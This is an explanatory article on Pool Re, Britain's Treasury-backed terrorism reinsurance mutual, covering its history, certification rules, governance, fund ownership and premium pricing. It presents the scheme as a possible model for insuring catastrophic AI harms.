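# Pool Re's reserve and the fee it pays the Treasury, as a model for insuring AI catastrophes

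## What Pool Re is and why Britain created it

Pool Reinsurance Company Limited, or Pool Re, sells British insurers reinsurance against terrorism. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to cover part of what they may have to pay their customers. Pool Re opened in 1993, after private reinsurers stopped covering terrorism because of bombings by the Irish Republican Army (IRA). It belongs to the insurers that buy from it. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, has promised to lend to it without limit if its own money runs out. In its annual report for 2025–26, Pool Re (2026) put the value of what it reinsures at £2.3 trillion.

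### The chain of cover behind one office building

An office block in Leeds might cost £50 million to rebuild (the figures in this example are invented). Its owner pays a property insurer a yearly premium, and the insurer promises to pay if the building burns down. This works because the insurer collects premiums from thousands of owners, and few of their buildings burn in any one year.

But the insurer may also cover the blocks on either side, and one explosion could wreck them all. So it buys reinsurance. It agrees to bear the first £10 million of such losses in a year, which is its retention, and a reinsurer pays the rest. The reinsurer faces the same risk, because it has made this promise to many insurers that cover buildings in the same streets. So it buys its own cover, called retrocession.

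Each sale moves the risk of a large loss to someone with more capital or a wider spread of risks. The chain stops when no private firm will insure the next layer of losses at a price anyone would pay. A government can then provide a backstop, which is a promise to pay losses beyond what private insurers and their pool can bear.

Pool Re is the reinsurer in this chain for terrorism in Great Britain. If a terrorist bomb destroys the Leeds block, the owner still claims from the ordinary property insurer. That insurer handles the claim under the same definitions and exclusions as the property policy, according to Pool Re's brochure on the scheme (2024). It pays the owner £50 million, bears £10 million of that as its retention and recovers £40 million from Pool Re. An insurer that can recover losses from Pool Re in this way is called a member.

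Pool Re in turn buys retrocession from international reinsurers and HM Treasury. Sixty-five reinsurers provide £2.75 billion of it, as reported by Gallin (2026) in *Pool Re finalises renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement*. The Treasury provides the rest, known as the backstop, under a contract called the Retrocession Agreement.

### How terrorism cover disappeared

On 10 April 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in the City of London. In City AM's profile *Pool Re*, the company's chief executive, Tom Clementi, described the bombing as the last straw for the private market. Losses were arriving too fast, he said, and reinsurers withdrew.

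Once the reinsurers withdrew, the insurer of the Leeds block would have to bear the whole £50 million loss itself, along with the full loss on every neighbouring block it insured. Insurers could stop covering city centres, or keep covering fires and storms but exclude terrorism. They chose to exclude terrorism, and these exclusions became standard after the Baltic Exchange attack, according to Insurance Age's *Pool Re seeks to boost take-up of terrorism cover by SMEs*. An owner's policy could then cover an electrical fire but not a bomb. Angela Knight, who chairs Pool Re, makes a stronger claim in the annual report, that businesses in the major cities could no longer get building insurance at all. The other evidence fits better with the narrower account, in which property insurance remained available without terrorism cover.

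Then, in April 1993, the IRA exploded a truck bomb in Bishopsgate, a short walk from the Baltic Exchange.

Reinsurers had reason to leave not only because the claims were large but also because terrorism losses are hard to predict. Insurers can estimate next year's fires from a long record of past ones, but past bombings give no such guide, because bombers decide how often to strike and can pick the most expensive street in the country. The government could not easily leave property owners without terrorism cover, since lenders and investors want to know that a damaged building will be rebuilt. In a review of Pool Re, HM Treasury (2022) found that comprehensive terrorism cover had become a precondition for many investors.

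### What the 1993 Act allowed

The *Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993* became law on 27 May 1993. It lets ministers spend public money to meet their obligations under a reinsurance agreement, or a related guarantee, for terrorist damage to property in Great Britain. Parliament set no cap on this spending, providing "such sums as may be necessary". Ministers must lay a copy of each agreement before both Houses, and any money they receive in return goes into the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account. The power first belonged to the Secretary of State and passed to the Treasury in 1998.

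The Act does not mention Pool Re, a premium or a reserve. These are covered in the contract between Pool Re and the government, which they first signed on 30 July 1993 and replaced in 2015, 2019, 2022 and 2025. They have therefore been able to renegotiate most of the scheme without new legislation. The Act also allowed the first agreement to cover events that happened before it was signed, including the Bishopsgate bombing.

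### What the scheme covers

Of the £2.3 trillion, £1.9 trillion is commercial property and £0.4 trillion is business interruption, the income a firm loses while it cannot trade normally. These are sums insured, the most that policies could pay if everything they cover were lost at once, not forecasts of losses.

The cover applies to the land mass of England, Wales and Scotland, but not to Northern Ireland, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man. It also excludes most private homes, although a flat can qualify if, for instance, a company or a local council owns it. Under the model reinsurance contract annexed to HM Treasury's *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025), Pool Re does not pay for nuclear installations, for losses under motor, marine or aviation policies, or for damage from war, riot or civil commotion.

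Owners choose whether to buy terrorism cover. Respondents to the Treasury's review estimated that only 10 to 20 per cent of eligible businesses bought it, and Insurance Age reported in 2026 that about 4 per cent of small and medium-sized firms had it. A scheme can therefore reinsure trillions of pounds of property and still leave most businesses uninsured against terrorism.

Pool Re's scope has widened since 1993, when it reinsured damage from fire and explosion and the resulting loss of income. In 2002 the scheme moved to all risks, which added chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It later added partial cover for cyber-terrorism. Pool Re does not pay for ruined computers or lost data, but it does pay if a hacker causes a fire, explosion or flood that damages a building, unless a government controls the hackers. The contract's definition of a computer virus now includes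 code that an AI system generates or operates. Cover for firms that lost trade without suffering any damage came last. Sheehan (2018) explained in *Pool Re terror cover to expand as UK Gov changes law* that a business shut behind a police cordon had no physical damage and so could not claim. The *Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993* originally covered only damage and its consequences, so Parliament had to amend it through the *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019*. A business with this cover can now claim if the police close off its premises, or for up to three months if an attack within a mile keeps customers away.

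### Who decides that an event was terrorism

Pool Re pays only after HM Treasury certifies an act of terrorism, or a tribunal overrules the Treasury's refusal to do so. The Retrocession Agreement uses the same definition of terrorism as the 1993 Act. The attacker must have acted on behalf of, or in connection with, an organisation that carries out activities directed at overthrowing or influencing a government, British or foreign, by force or violence. The Act counts any "association or combination of persons" as an organisation, so this requirement is easy to meet, but on a plain reading it excludes an attacker with no ties to anybody.

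British criminal law defines terrorism differently. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it is the use or threat of action to influence the government or intimidate the public, in order to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause (Cooley, *Insurance Contracts and Terrorism*). This test does not require an organisation. The law firm DAC Beachcroft, in *Terrorism definitions invite renewed scrutiny*, called the two definitions materially different and warned of disputes over coverage. A court could convict a lone attacker of terrorism without Pool Re covering the shops he burned. Pool Re's guide to the scheme (2024) also excludes bomb hoaxes and threats, because no act of terrorism has occurred for the Treasury to certify.

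In 2004 the Treasury published general principles for interpreting the definition, and it returned to the subject in an open letter to Clementi in August 2025 (HM Treasury, 2025).

The procedure is meant to be quick. An insurer that suspects terrorism tells Pool Re, which notifies the Treasury. The Treasury then has 21 days to issue or refuse a certificate. A certificate binds the insurer too, so the insurer cannot later argue to its customer that the event wasn't terrorism. Pool Re then has 28 days to classify the attack as conventional or non-conventional (nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological or cyber). It does this because members can have a different retention for each.

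The Treasury is in an awkward position because it decides whether the scheme pays and may have to lend the money if the loss is large enough. The safeguard is a tribunal of three arbitrators. Pool Re appoints one and the Treasury another, both from a panel of government barristers with high security clearance. The President of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators appoints the third, who must be a retired judge of the Supreme Court or the Court of Appeal. Either side can start the case once the 21 days are up, and most later steps have seven-day limits. The tribunal can hear secret evidence from one side without the other present, and then gives the absent side only a summary. It decides by majority, and neither side can appeal. Only Pool Re and the Treasury are parties, so the owner of the Leeds block would have to rely on Pool Re to argue the case.

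### The Machzike Hadath fire

In the early hours of 23 March 2026, arsonists set fire to ambulances belonging to Hatzola, a Jewish ambulance charity, in the car park of the Machzike Hadath synagogue in Golders Green, north London. Oxygen cylinders in the ambulances exploded and damaged nearby homes, according to Insurance Business' *Jewish London ambulance attack triggers counter-terror probe*. That article and *Terrorismo ou antissemitismo?* (2026), from the Portuguese news site ECO, give the number of ambulances as four. Pool Re's annual report gives it as three and also reports damage to the synagogue.

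Police treated the fire as an antisemitic hate crime, though counter-terrorism officers ran the investigation. A hate crime alone would not meet Pool Re's definition, which depends on whether an organisation was involved and on its aims towards a government. There was some evidence that an organisation was involved. Faith Matters (2026) reported that a new group calling itself Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamia had claimed responsibility for the arson on Telegram, though nobody had verified this. The group's post said the synagogue was the main target because of its links to Israel, and cited a visit Rishi Sunak made as prime minister to express British support for Israel.

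ECO reported on 7 April that the security service MI5 had not ruled out involvement by the Iranian state, and Pool Re's contract excludes losses from hostilities or an "act of foreign enemy". Two weeks after the fire, insurers had no certificate, and the fire might have been a hate crime, terrorism or the work of a hostile state. ECO wrote that the courts would have the last word, but the contract gives it to the tribunal. According to the public account, the matter did not need to go that far, because the Treasury certified the fire as an act of terrorism, as Pool Re's annual report, published in July, records.

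Even with a certificate, the scheme would cover only some of the damage. Repairs to the synagogue are the kind of loss it covers, once the insurer has used up its retention for the year. It would not cover most of the damaged homes, or the ambulances if Hatzola had insured them under motor policies. The government promised to pay for new ambulances anyway (Department of Health and Social Care, *Government to replace ambulances following charity arson attack*).

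### The claims so far

Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 certified events since 1993, less than a tenth of the £7.4 billion fund it has built from premiums and investment returns, and has never called on the Treasury's guarantee. A few large bombs account for most of the money, so the average of about £49 million an event is misleading. The costliest were the IRA's vehicle bombs in Bishopsgate in April 1993 and in central Manchester in June 1996. The total excludes the Baltic Exchange bomb, which predates Pool Re's cover, and the losses that members bore under their retentions.

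Every claim on Pool Re up to the Treasury's review of March 2022 came from a conventional attack. These claims are decent evidence that the scheme can pay for city-centre bombings, but almost no evidence that it can pay for the chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks it later began to cover.

People who design insurance for AI study Pool Re because catastrophic harm from AI would present insurers with much the same problem that led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism in 1992. Insurers have hardly any claims history to help them set prices, one event could affect many policyholders at once, and deliberate misuse of an AI system is hard to predict from past accidents. Pool Re has kept terrorism cover available for more than thirty years.

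## Who owns Pool Re and what the Treasury controls

Pool Re is a mutual, which means that its customers own it as members. An ordinary reinsurer raises capital from shareholders, who hope to profit from the premiums its customers pay. Pool Re has no shares. It is a company limited by guarantee, a legal form in which members promise to contribute a fixed sum, usually a token one, if the company fails. Its capital came from members' premiums, as Pool Re's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) explains, and from the returns on investing them. Because members are trading with a company they own, Pool Re pays no tax on its underwriting profit, though it pays tax on investment returns.

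### What members gain and owe

Pool Re has more than 100 members, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026). They include commercial insurers, Lloyd's syndicates and captives, which are insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks. Lloyd's syndicates are groups of investors that sell insurance in the Lloyd's of London market, and a firm called a managing agent runs each one. Under Pool Re's *Membership Agreement*, the managing agent is the member, and it counts as a separate member for each syndicate it brings in.

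Any insurer that is licensed for general insurance and covers risks in Great Britain can apply to become a member of Pool Re, and Pool Re's board decides whether to admit it. The members own Pool Re, and only insurers it reinsures can be members, so an outside investor cannot buy a stake. An insurer that ends its reinsurance contract stops being a member, and one that loses its membership loses its cover for new policies.

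A member's votes depend on how much premium it places with Pool Re, so the largest insurers have the most influence. The board appoints directors, who must then stand for election at each annual general meeting.

Members also receive dividends in proportion to the premium they have paid. The contract with the Treasury fixes the dividend as a percentage of annual profit. Dividends totalled £597 million between 2016 and 2025. The latest, for the financial year 2024–25, was £86.4 million, about a third of that year's premium revenue of £263.3 million.

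In return, members accept close supervision. Each must tell Pool Re its exposure by 15 August every year, so that Pool Re can set the member's premium and retention. It must open its records to inspectors from Pool Re or the government, at its own expense, and appoint a professional loss adjuster for any claim it expects to exceed £100,000. It pays its premium in four instalments, and Pool Re owes it nothing while an instalment is overdue. A member can leave on 90 days' notice.

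### Why members cannot choose which risks to pass on

Suppose an insurer covers ten buildings (the figures are invented). Nine are in quiet towns, and each has an expected terrorism loss of £1,000 a year. The tenth is beside Parliament and has an expected loss of £41,000. The total is £50,000, so a reinsurer that took all ten could charge £5,000 a building and break even on average. But if the insurer kept the nine safe buildings and passed on only the tenth, the reinsurer would collect £5,000 against an expected loss of £41,000. If the reinsurer then raised its price, insurers would have even more reason to keep the safe buildings themselves. This problem is called adverse selection.

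A reinsurer can reduce the problem by charging more for the building beside Parliament, and Pool Re now bases each member's premium on its exposure. But no pricing model captures everything an insurer or an owner knows. The owner may have received threats, for instance, or have let space to a controversial tenant.

Members cannot choose which terrorism risks to reinsure with Pool Re. Pool Re's *Aggregate Excess of Loss Treaty Reinsurance Agreement*, which it published as a draft subject to the Treasury's final agreement, requires a member to reinsure every policy under which it covers terrorism against eligible property in Great Britain. The main exception is for policies in which British property is incidental, which means, among other things, that it makes up less than 10 per cent of the sum insured. Pool Re's chief underwriting officer can also agree to leave a risk out.

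Other rules stop members from avoiding this one. A member can sell terrorism cover for a building only if it also provides the ordinary property cover, and when it offers ordinary cover, it must also offer terrorism cover if the customer asks. A member cannot move the cover for its low-risk buildings to a sister company outside the pool, because companies in the same group must either join Pool Re or stop selling terrorism cover in Great Britain. Pool Re can excuse a sister company that operates independently if complying would cause severe hardship.

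The treaty also restricts owners, who could otherwise insure only their riskiest properties. If the owner of the Leeds office block from the earlier example also has a warehouse in rural Lincolnshire, it must buy terrorism cover for both or for neither, even if different insurers cover them. The treaty exempts people who have no real choice, such as a tenant whose lease requires terrorism cover on one building. A subsidiary that controls its own insurance can decide separately from its parent. If an owner refuses to comply, the member must end that owner's terrorism cover as soon as practicable.

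Pool Re sets a minimum retention for each member, but a member can agree to keep more of the risk. Members can also buy reinsurance elsewhere to cover their retention.

These rules probably work well against selection within a portfolio, but they can do little about selection between owners. An owner in central London has more reason to buy terrorism cover than one in a village, and neither has to buy it. Since most eligible businesses don't, Pool Re must still insure a disproportionate share of property in the places that terrorists are most likely to attack.

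The Treasury would have to lend to Pool Re if bad risks exhausted the fund, so the Retrocession Agreement obliges Pool Re to enforce the selection rules against its members.

### The Treasury's powers

An unlimited guarantee could tempt the company that holds it to pay its reserve out to its owners and leave the government to cover the losses from the next bomb. The Treasury guards against this by requiring Pool Re to get its written consent for a list of actions. Pool Re's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024) says these consent rights are meant to keep the company's activities within the intended scope of the guarantee.

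Under the 2025 agreement, Pool Re needs HM Treasury's consent to borrow more than £10 million in total, apart from ordinary dealings with its bankers. It also needs consent to sell a material part of its assets, propose a change to its articles of association (the company's constitution), take steps towards winding itself up, or buy retrocession from private reinsurers. It can borrow, lend, sell assets or give guarantees without consent if the total stays below 2.5 per cent of the year's premium, or about £6.7 million at the 2025–26 level.

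Pool Re must pay its members a dividend of the agreed percentage of profit as long as it has a Surplus, which broadly means retained earnings above £1 billion. It needs the Treasury's consent to pay more or to skip the dividend. The Treasury cannot unreasonably refuse a request to skip it, but the contract puts no such limit on refusing a larger payout.

Pool Re's board sets premiums and retentions each year and approves the guidelines for investing the fund. These decisions matter a great deal to a guarantor, but the Treasury has only an indirect say over prices, for instance when a change to the treaty's wording would probably move Pool Re's annual premium by more than £5 million.

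The Treasury can also nominate people for one seat on the board, currently held by Dame Susan Owen. This right comes from the articles of association, not from the Retrocession Agreement. It does not give the Treasury control of the board, which has ten members and decides whether to appoint the nominee. Members cannot abolish the right without the Treasury's consent, which is required for any change to the articles.

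Pool Re must grant the Treasury a floating charge if the Treasury asks for one. A floating charge is security over whatever assets a company holds at a given time, which the company can keep trading until it defaults. The Treasury would then rank ahead of ordinary creditors. Pool Re cannot grant such a charge to anyone else without permission.

The Treasury's strongest power is probably its right to end the agreement. Either side can do so on 120 days' notice expiring on 31 March, which means giving notice by about the start of December. The Treasury can also end it immediately if Pool Re becomes insolvent, commits a material breach or changes its articles without consent. In either case, the guarantee continues for policies that have already begun. But if the guarantee ended, Pool Re could not easily go on selling unlimited cover, and the treaty would allow it to cancel its members' contracts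 at once.

### Why the statisticians counted Pool Re as government

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) assigns every organisation to a sector of the economy to compile Britain's national accounts. In February 2020 it placed Pool Re in central government. According to Gangcuangco's *Pool Re classified as part of UK government*, the ONS backdated the decision to 8 March 1993, the day the company was created.

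The ONS follows international statistical rules, under which a government can control an organisation's policy without owning it (ONS, 2025). A publicly controlled organisation whose main activity is not selling in a market counts as part of government, whatever its legal form. Most of the BBC falls into this group.

The ONS announcement referred readers to its classification guide for the reasons behind Pool Re's classification. A finding of government control is unsurprising, because the insurers that own Pool Re cannot rewrite its constitution, close it or vote themselves a larger dividend without the Treasury's consent. It is less obvious why Pool Re counts as a non-market body, since it charges premiums and makes a profit. Part of the reason may be that it can sell unlimited cover only because the state backs it.

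Pool Re opposed the classification, and its *Annual Report 2020* (2022) says the company had "strongly made the case for maintaining the status quo". Intelligent Insurer's *ONS classifies Pool Re to the central government subsector* (2020) noted that the classification did not directly affect Pool Re's ownership or legal status. But public bodies have to follow government rules on spending and pay, which a private company owned by insurers had good reason to avoid. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, gave Pool Re an exemption until 31 March 2021.

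### What the Framework Agreement changed

HM Treasury's *Framework Agreement Between Her Majesty’s Treasury and Pool Reinsurance Company Limited* (2022) sets out how the public-sector rules apply to Pool Re. The Treasury now approves Pool Re's annual budget, and Pool Re must ask the Treasury before spending on anything novel or contentious. Pool Re may pay no more than 20 people above £150,000, and none of them more than the chief executive. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, became Pool Re's auditor, and the Treasury includes Pool Re's accounts in its own. Pool Re kept full autonomy over its investment strategy, within guidelines that its board approves.

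The largest change was that the chief executive, Tom Clementi, became an accounting officer, the person who answers to Parliament for how a public body uses its money. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, can summon him to give evidence.

He therefore has a duty as a director to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, and a personal responsibility as accounting officer for value for money in public spending. If the board tells him to do something that conflicts with his responsibility as accounting officer, he must state his objections and inform the Treasury's most senior official. If the board still insists, he asks it for a written direction and then carries it out.

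The Framework Agreement has little legal force. It creates no legal powers, and the Retrocession Agreement prevails where the two conflict. HM Treasury's *HMT review of Pool Re* proposed amending the 1993 Act to give ministers the power to order any public body with a guarantee under the Act to follow government controls.

### Who would get the fund if the scheme ended

Pool Re legally owns the £7.4 billion. The Framework Agreement confirms this, and confirms that the 2020 classification did not change it. Members do not own the money the way a saver owns a bank deposit, although Knight, the company's chair, calls it "our Members funds" and writes that Pool Re holds it in trust. The Membership Agreement has no clause that divides the fund among members or pays a share to a member that leaves.

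If the Treasury gave notice and Pool Re decided to close, Pool Re would first have to cover its running costs, its members' claims and its private retrocession. The Treasury could collect what Pool Re still owed it, including any past support not yet repaid, only from the money left over. Pool Re had no claims outstanding in March 2026, so if it had closed then without a new attack, billions of pounds would have been left.

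None of the 27 articles in the Retrocession Agreement gives this remainder to the Treasury. If Pool Re were wound up voluntarily, anything left after it paid its debts would go to its members under the Insolvency Act 1986, unless its articles of association provide otherwise. The Treasury could still delay a payout, because its consent rights survive the end of the agreement for as long as it has any liability under the guarantee. Those rights would lapse once the last policies had expired and Pool Re had settled the claims on them.

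The Treasury therefore has a strong bargaining position but no clear entitlement to the remainder. The members have a better legal claim, though it could produce odd results. Because membership ends with the reinsurance contract, the members when Pool Re closed would not be the same insurers that had paid in since 1993. Unless the articles provide for former members, an insurer that joined last year could share in the fund while one that left after thirty years got nothing. The businesses whose premiums ultimately paid for the cover are not members.

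### Whether shared ownership makes members careful

The usual argument for a mutual is that its members have their own money at stake. If one insurer pays inflated claims and passes them on to the mutual, the loss reduces the fund that all the members built and everyone's dividend. Each member should therefore have a reason to be careful and to want the others to be careful too.

This incentive is weaker than it sounds. If a member that supplies 1 per cent of Pool Re's premium passes on £1 million of claims it should have rejected, its own share of the cost is only £10,000, even if the whole amount comes out of dividends. Pool Re has more than 100 members, so each bears only a small part of the harm it does to the pool. The retention gives a member a much stronger reason to be careful, because the member bears the first losses alone unless it has bought other reinsurance for them. Members'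 retentions totalled £452 million after April 2025 and £536 million after April 2026. In 2025–26 one member reported a claim from an event that the Treasury went on to certify, presumably the Machzike Hadath fire. The claim fell within that member's retention and cost Pool Re nothing.

The members own Pool Re together, but their interests can also differ from those of building owners and taxpayers. If an insurer passes the cost of reinsurance on to its customers and keeps the dividend, it may prefer a high premium with a high dividend to a low premium. Building owners would prefer the low premium. Taxpayers would prefer Pool Re to charge enough and keep the money, because a larger fund makes Pool Re less likely to call on the Treasury. The fund would be about 8 per cent larger today if Pool Re had kept the £597 million, not counting any return on it.

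Like the owners, the Treasury, as guarantor, has a reason to take money out of the fund. Its fee for 2025–26 was £233.1 million, well over twice the latest dividend. To deal with this, the contract fixes in advance how much each can take, so the main thing the board can still adjust is the level of premiums.

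## How premiums are set and whether security measures lower them

Until April 2025, Pool Re charged for terrorism cover from a price list, or tariff, with rates that depended on a building's location and the type of cover. It now charges each member one price for its whole portfolio, based on a model of terrorist attacks. This affects how Pool Re can reward good security, because under the tariff each policy had its own premium, and Pool Re could take a percentage off for a well-protected building.

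### The tariff

Pool Re divided the country into zones. It agreed the rate for each zone with HM Treasury from time to time and listed the rates in its underwriting manuals. Jonathan Gray, its chief underwriting officer, described the process in Pool Re's 2023–24 annual report. For each policy, a member insurer discussed terrorism cover with the customer, looked up the rate in the manual, gave a quote, sold the cover and declared it to Pool Re. Members paid Pool Re each quarter.

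The tariff also largely determined what owners paid, because insurers based their own prices on it. In October 2022 Pool Re cut its rates by 14 per cent on average and by up to 30 per cent outside urban areas, hoping that more businesses would buy cover. Its premium income fell by only about 5 per cent in 2023–24, to £262 million, partly because inflation had raised the value of what it reinsured.

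The tariff did not depend on how much of a member's property a single attack could destroy. Suppose two insurers each cover five £20 million buildings at the same tariff rate (the figures are invented). The first insurer's buildings stand on one street, and the second's are in five different towns. Each street has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a bomb that destroys everything on it. Both insurers have an expected loss of £100,000 a year and pay the same premium.

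Suppose each insurer now has a retention of £20 million. A bomb on the first insurer's street causes a loss of £100 million, and Pool Re pays £80 million of it. That costs Pool Re £80,000 a year on average. A bomb on any of the second insurer's streets causes a loss of £20 million, which that insurer bears alone. Pool Re pays the second insurer only if bombs hit two of its streets in the same year. The first insurer should therefore pay much more for reinsurance than the second.

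### One price for each member

Under the treaty, a member sends Pool Re a return each year that lists its exposure. Pool Re runs the portfolio through its model and offers prices for different retentions. The member chooses one and pays a fixed premium for the year, although the draft treaty lets Pool Re change the premium during the year if the return contained a material error or the member's exposure changes materially. Every member signs the same contract and cannot negotiate its wording. Only the premium and the retentions differ.

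A member that keeps more risk pays less. If the first insurer in the example raised its retention to £40 million, Pool Re's average cost would fall from £80,000 a year to £60,000. Pool Re plans to make the lowest retentions worse value over time, so that members keep more risk. The Treasury required the move to a treaty as a condition of its unlimited guarantee.

In any year, a member bears no more than the higher of its two retentions, one for conventional attacks and one for non-conventional attacks. A member with retentions of £100 million and £90 million would therefore bear at most £100 million, whatever mix of attacks occurred.

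In the annual report for 2025–26, Clementi wrote that members' retentions rose from £275 million before the treaty to £452 million after it. This comparison makes the change look larger than it was, because £275 million was the limit on members' losses from one event, and their limit for the whole year was already £450 million in 2023. The treaty dropped the limit per event and kept an annual one. Members now bear more of the loss from a single very large attack, but the most they could lose in a year with several attacks barely changed at first. The rise to £536 million in April 2026 increased their maximum loss both from a single attack and over a whole year.

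The treaty also changed which attacks a year's premium pays for. Under the tariff, Pool Re covered each policy from its start date to its end date. The treaty covers attacks that begin between 1 April and 31 March, whenever the owner's policy started. When the treaty took effect on 1 April 2025, many policies were partway through their year, and members had already paid Pool Re for the remaining months. Pool Re returned more than £115 million so that members would not pay twice.

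To avoid sudden jumps in price, Pool Re planned to keep the first treaty premiums within floors and ceilings based on the old tariff. The first year's prices are therefore a poor guide to the prices the model would produce without those limits. Pool Re ended the link to the old scheme for 2026–27, according to its latest annual report.

Pool Re no longer sets a rate for the Leeds office block. The block's insurer pays Pool Re one sum for thousands of buildings and decides how to recover the cost from customers. It can charge the owner for the risk to that block, or spread the cost across all its property insurance customers.

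### What the model takes in

The pricing model uses a list of attack scenarios, each with an estimated frequency. Some involve conventional weapons and others chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones. In 2023–24 Pool Re spent six months reviewing the scenarios with government departments, private experts and academics. They revised the frequencies and added scenarios to reflect changes in how terrorists attack. An independent firm later reviewed the model's assumptions and governance.

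Location affects how likely an attack is and determines which of a member's buildings one explosion could damage together. Pool Re can assess both using the member's exposure return.

Pool Re also scores how attractive a site is to terrorists. In 2024–25 it built a framework that rates sites by the intent and capability of possible attackers rather than by property value. A synagogue could therefore count as more likely to be attacked than a warehouse worth ten times as much. Pool Re used the framework to review about 200 major policyholders and added the scores to its model. The next year it automated a score for terrorists' intent. Its analysts have access to briefings from the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, part of MI5, and to other intelligence that private insurers cannot buy.

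Much of the pricing still depends on judgement. Pool Re has paid claims for only 13 events since 1993, too few to show how often a truck bomb will go off in a particular city, and none of them was a chemical or nuclear attack. The model probably ranks members better than the tariff did, since it accounts for how concentrated each member's portfolio is. It is much harder to know whether the overall level of premiums is right.

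The threat scores also measure attackers, not defences. Barriers and trained staff may make an attack less damaging, but they do not directly change how much a terrorist group wants to attack the building.

### The Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool

Under the tariff, Pool Re had rewarded security differently, with discounts offered through Crowded Places, a programme of the National Counter Terrorism Security Office, the police unit that advises businesses on protection. In February 2018 Pool Re added the Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool (VSAT), an online questionnaire for medium and large businesses. Members could offer customers with effective security measures 5 per cent off the terrorism premium (Insurance Journal, 2018).

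Pool Re later relaunched the tool and raised the discount to 7.5 per cent (The Insurer, *Pool Re relaunches VSAT; upgrades premium discount to 7.5%*). By October 2022 the discount, which Pool Re called a Loss Mitigation Credit, was 10 per cent and lasted three years, according to a leaflet for businesses (Pool Re, 2022).

To apply for the discount, a business answered between 10 and 35 multiple-choice questions in each of five categories: building protection, staff protection, protection of computers and data, everyday upkeep of the premises, and plans for handling risks and emergencies. No single measure, such as a barrier or a camera system, earned the discount by itself.

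The software compared the answers with government advice and rated each category red, amber or green. A business that met the required standard received a certificate and sent it to its broker or insurer to claim the discount, which the insurer had to apply. A business that fell short paid no penalty and could make improvements and answer the questions again. Pool Re kept the business's answers confidential.

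The leaflet does not give the pass mark or mention any inspection before Pool Re issued a certificate. The score came from a business's own answers, so a business that wanted the discount had a reason to overstate its security. Inspecting every site would have added costs, perhaps more than many of the discounts were worth.

In March 2024 Pool Re reinsured £2.2 trillion of property and business interruption, and its premium revenue for the year was £262.7 million, or about £119 for each £1 million insured. At this average rate, cover for the £50 million Leeds block would cost about £6,000 a year. The 10 per cent discount would save its owner £600 a year, or £1,800 over three years, compared with £300 a year at the original 5 per cent. The real figures would depend on the rate for Leeds and on what the insurer added to it.

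The block would only just have been large enough to qualify. When the discount was 7.5 per cent, the tool was open only to policyholders whose property was insured for at least £50 million in total and was not mainly residential, according to youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re video introducing their Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*.

Pool Re reported that the number of businesses using the tool rose by 40 per cent in 2023–24, but it did not give the starting number. The increase could have been from 50 businesses to 70, or from 1,000 to 1,400. The figure also counts businesses that used the tool, whether or not they earned a discount.

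### Whether the discount survived the treaty

The evidence is mixed on whether security measures still lower premiums under the treaty scheme. Pool Re's December 2024 guide to the scheme has an appendix on premium discounts, so Pool Re evidently meant to keep discounts of some kind. Pool Re's undated web page, *Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*, lists a 10 per cent discount for three years, but it could predate the treaty.

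Under the treaty, each member pays a single premium, and the draft's clauses on premium mention no reduction for secure buildings. Pool Re could still charge a member less if more of its customers held certificates, but the member would then have to decide how much of the saving to pass on to each customer. Previously, the building's owner could claim a 10 per cent reduction.

Gray's comments in the latest annual report suggest that the discount no longer matters much. An interviewer asked him how underwriting would change under Martyn's Law, the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, which will require many venues to prepare for attacks once its implementation period ends in 2027. Gray said that if the security industry introduced a recognised rating for compliance, underwriters might use it in scoring risks. He spoke of this as a future possibility and did not mention Pool Re's own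 certificate, which would be odd if insurers still used it widely. The formal status of the 10 per cent discount remains unclear.

In June 2026 Pool Re launched another assessment tool, TERRA, whose results policyholders can show to their insurers. An insurer could offer a lower price or better terms for a good result. It is unclear whether any result earns a fixed percentage discount. Such a discount would be harder to apply than under the tariff, because Pool Re no longer charges a separate premium for each building.

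### Paying insurers to include terrorism cover

Pool Re introduced a different discount in April 2026, the SME (small and medium-sized enterprise) Incentive Scheme. It reduces the price of reinsurance for members that include terrorism cover as standard in their policies for small businesses, at little or no extra cost to the customer. Members receive the discount for covering more businesses, regardless of how secure those businesses are.

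The scheme is meant to raise the very low take-up among small businesses by making terrorism cover standard. Under the old system, an owner had to ask for it and the insurer had to process it separately, which was a lot of work for a small premium. The scheme should also reduce the selection between owners described earlier, because businesses in quiet towns would join the pool along with those in central London.

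Pool Re expects members to need six to nine months to change their systems. In the report published in July, Gray said momentum would follow "once the first Member moves", which suggests that no insurer had yet publicly committed its whole commercial portfolio.

Pool Re also made it easier for small businesses to insure against losing trade when an attack does no damage to their premises. It cut its rates for this cover by 60 per cent and lowered the retentions. Small businesses can now buy it for terrorism even if they have no similar cover for other risks.

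Including terrorism cover as standard could make it harder to reward security. A shop that gets the cover at no extra cost has no terrorism premium for an insurer to discount by 10 per cent. Pool Re has good reason to accept this, because a small shop would have saved very little from the discount and could lose everything without cover.

### Whether discounts make owners more careful

Pool Re has published little evidence that the discount changed what owners did. The growth in users shows that more businesses were interested in the tool, but not that any of them became safer. Some may have already met the standard and received the discount without changing anything. To measure the discount's effect, a study would have to compare how security changed at businesses that used the tool with how it changed at similar businesses that were not offered a discount.

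Pool Re quotes two satisfied clients on its web page. The retailer Next wrote that the tool had shown it where it was strong and where it needed to improve. The property firm JLL wrote that a large landlord had come to understand its security better and had obtained the discount. Neither named a security measure installed to earn the discount, and Pool Re chose which comments to publish.

A better example comes from King's Cross in London, where Pool Re's consultants studied a 67-acre estate of offices, shops and public spaces. They surveyed the site, chose several severe but credible attacks and used computer blast models to estimate the damage and rebuilding time. The estate's senior manager, Andy Slatter, said their clear recommendations had been pivotal in securing a budget for improvements, including better protection against vehicles used as weapons. This is only one client's account,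 but it describes an actual change, prompted by advice rather than a discount.

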